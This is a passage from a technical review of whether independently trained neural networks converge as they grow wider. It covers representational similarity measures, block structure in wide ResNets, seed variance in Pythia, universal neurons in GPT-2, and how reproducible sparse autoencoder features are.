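| 8 | 1.0 | 15.7 points |
| 32 | 4.4 | 6.1 points |

By this formula, identifiability falls slowly as a layer gets wider. With eight-dimensional data, the layer has to become 16 times wider for the gap to halve.

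On MNIST, large fixed weights made the neurons' original order almost as good as the best reordering, and averaging the networks worked without matching their neurons first. The effect was weaker in residual networks on CIFAR-10. Fixing some connections at zero (F = 0) was not enough, even though it removes the exact permutation symmetry, because a neuron that lacks one pixel can usually recover the information from neighbouring pixels. The exception is data in which single input coordinates carry much of the variation.

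Forced matching requires the fixed weights to be large compared with the trained ones, so each neuron stays close to a random feature. Bürgin and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network in this state cannot approximate certain functions well. Much as in the kernel regime, the runs agree partly because training changes each neuron so little.

### Representations that become more alike, and a block that does not

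Comparisons of whole layers at first gave more encouraging results for width. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, at 0.25 to 7 times a base width. Their measure finds pairs of directions, one in each network, whose activity correlates as strongly as possible, and gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity. By this measure, wider networks were much more similar to one another than narrower networks were.

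The wider networks were also more accurate, and the correlation between test accuracy and the distance between runs was −0.96. The greater similarity may therefore come from better learning rather than width itself. In a second experiment that supports this explanation, Morcos and colleagues trained networks to memorise random labels, using the same labels in every run. In the later layers, these networks were no more similar to each other than to networks trained on the correct labels.

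Kornblith and colleagues found the same trend with CKA. Similarity between runs approached 1 as width grew, and did so at smaller widths in early layers than in late ones. They also tested how often each measure could match a layer in one run to the same layer in another. Linear CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time and the measure of Morcos and colleagues only 11.1%, so the earlier result needed this confirmation.

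Even so, the runs agreed on only a small part of each layer. In a final layer with 64 units, the networks shared about ten dimensions, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. CKA can still be high because the shared directions have the most variance.

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) studied residual networks with up to ten times the usual width. In the widest networks, and in very deep ones, they found a long series of consecutive layers with representations nearly identical to one another, which they called a block structure. Layers outside the block were fairly similar from run to run, but those inside it were highly dissimilar. By this measure, part of a very wide network can be less reproducible than a narrow network.

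The block consists of layers that all pass on the same dominant principal component. Since that component differs between runs, it can pull CKA close to zero even if the smaller components agree, as in the example with variances of 10 and 1. In a follow-up paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith traced the component to a small group of images that produce very large activations. In one run of a 164-layer network these images had blue backgrounds, and in another they had white ones. A plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly but had little effect on the second. Leaving the most dominant 10% of images out of the comparison removed the block in all three runs that the researchers examined, and in one of these runs leaving out 1% was enough.

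Scarce data might explain why these results differ. Extra width would make runs more alike until the network is too large for its training set, and then a block would form and the runs would diverge. Nguyen and colleagues have good evidence for the second part of this explanation, since the block appeared in narrower networks when they trained on fewer images. Similarly, Vyas and colleagues found that networks of different widths agreed closely when training on fresh data, but less closely once the data repeated.

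But the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because all three groups saw their main effects on CIFAR-10, and the block appeared with the full training set. The residual networks were also deeper, with up to 38 layers in the width comparison against about ten in the earlier studies, and depth, like width, adds capacity. The training procedure matters too. In the 2022 experiments, Nguyen and colleagues reduced or removed the block by altering the colours of training images, using smaller batches, starting from a network trained on other data, or penalising the dominant component directly. The penalty did not lower accuracy. Several of these changes also made separate runs more alike. Scarce data does make a block more likely in a wide network, but the experiment with fewer images compared layers within single networks, so its implication for different runs is an inference.

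### Outputs across runs, from images to text

Theory predicts that the variance of outputs between runs falls as 1/width, and results on individual images mostly agree. Nguyen and colleagues trained large groups of networks that differed only in their random seed. Networks of equal accuracy often made different mistakes. For many images, wider or deeper networks were correct in a larger share of runs, especially for images that smaller networks classified correctly often but not always. If 70% of runs classify an image correctly, two runs are both right or both wrong 58% of the time, and this rises to about 90% if 95% of runs are correct. Larger networks were more likely to get some other images wrong.

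Language models allow a finer comparison because they give a probability to every possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra loss from using one model's probabilities when the other's are correct. If one model gives two words equal chances and the other gives them 25% and 75%, the divergence is 0.14 nats. Over the course of training, it went through four phases:

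| Training steps | Predictions | Divergence between runs |
|---|---|---|
| up to 16 | almost uniform over all tokens | hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | approach overall word frequencies | falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | begin to depend on context | rises sharply |
| from 2,000 | depend on context more accurately | falls slowly, and faster in larger models |

Between steps 256 and 2,000, the runs became less alike, although the loss fell throughout. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they began. Runs agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens, they disagreed more at the end of training than before it.

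The kernel and mean-field theories aren't needed to explain the trend with size, because two models that both come close to the true probabilities of the text also come close to each other. Fehlauer and colleagues compared models by total size, not width, so their results show that larger models can agree more closely but not that width is the reason. Even their largest model is tiny by today's standards.

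### Neurons in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for individual neurons that recur across five runs of GPT-2. For each neuron in one run, they measured correlations over 100 million tokens and found its highest correlation with any neuron in each other run. They then subtracted the highest correlation they got after randomly mixing that run's neurons. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged over the other runs, was above 0.5.

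| Model | Universal neurons |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.16% |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 1.26% |
| GPT-2 medium | 1.3% (1,253 of 98,304) |

The larger GPT-2 had a lower share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small. Size alone does not explain the difference, because Pythia-160M is close to GPT-2 small in size and had less than a third of its share. Many of the universal neurons had a clear role, such as responding to one letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text. They were active rarely but strongly.

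In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five runs of GPT-2 small through training. With the same cut-off, the share of universal neurons grew from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' finding that training lowers the average correlation in image classifiers, because a small group of neurons can match well while the average stays low. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. After 300,000 steps, it was 11.3% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6.

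Nandan and colleagues also switched neurons off. Removing the universal ones changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing the others had little effect. Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons have larger weights, which may explain why they matter more. It would be remarkable if about 94% of the neurons in these layers were nearly dispensable, and that finding needs replication.

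### Claims that features are universal

Much of interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network do, relies on the hypothesis that the same features and mechanisms form in different models, so that a discovery about one model applies to others. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish versions of this hypothesis about outputs, algorithms and whole layers from the version that individual components do the same job in every network. The evidence for this last version is weak for most neurons.

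Researchers often look for features in combinations of neurons instead, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network with one wide hidden layer, trained to reproduce a model's activations with only a few hidden units active at a time. Researchers treat each hidden unit as a candidate feature. Autoencoders also start from random weights, so comparing two trained on the same model is another test of whether wide networks match.

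Independent training runs of wide networks often don't match. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 hidden units on one layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features recurred with a different seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match fell from 91.8% at a width of 512 to 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. The widest autoencoder also had twice as many units active at a time, so width may not account for the whole drop. The number of matched features still rose from 470 to 17,856, but the number of unmatched features grew proportionally faster.

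Some of the unmatched features are like the units of the rotated two-unit layer. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features which recur across seeds are mostly responsible for reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms of text. But they lie in small subspaces that do recur, and each autoencoder covers the same subspace with a different set of axes.

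Comparisons of language models at this coarser level give more support to universality. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that were each trained on a single language, with separate texts and no shared parameters. Their representations of translated sentences could still be aligned, and more closely as the models and their training sets grew. Alignment also worked for five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how attention heads respond to different kinds of token in four small models trained from different seeds. The large-scale layout was very similar across the four models, with smaller differences that the researchers did not explain.

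Interpretability researchers who explain a neuron or an autoencoder feature can therefore assume only that the explanation holds for the training run they studied. To use it in a retrained model, they have to find the matching neuron or feature, which may not exist. A failed search is also hard to interpret, because autoencoders can differ even when trained on the same model. If two such autoencoders share only 30% of their features, a similar overlap between autoencoders trained on different models does not show that the models differ.
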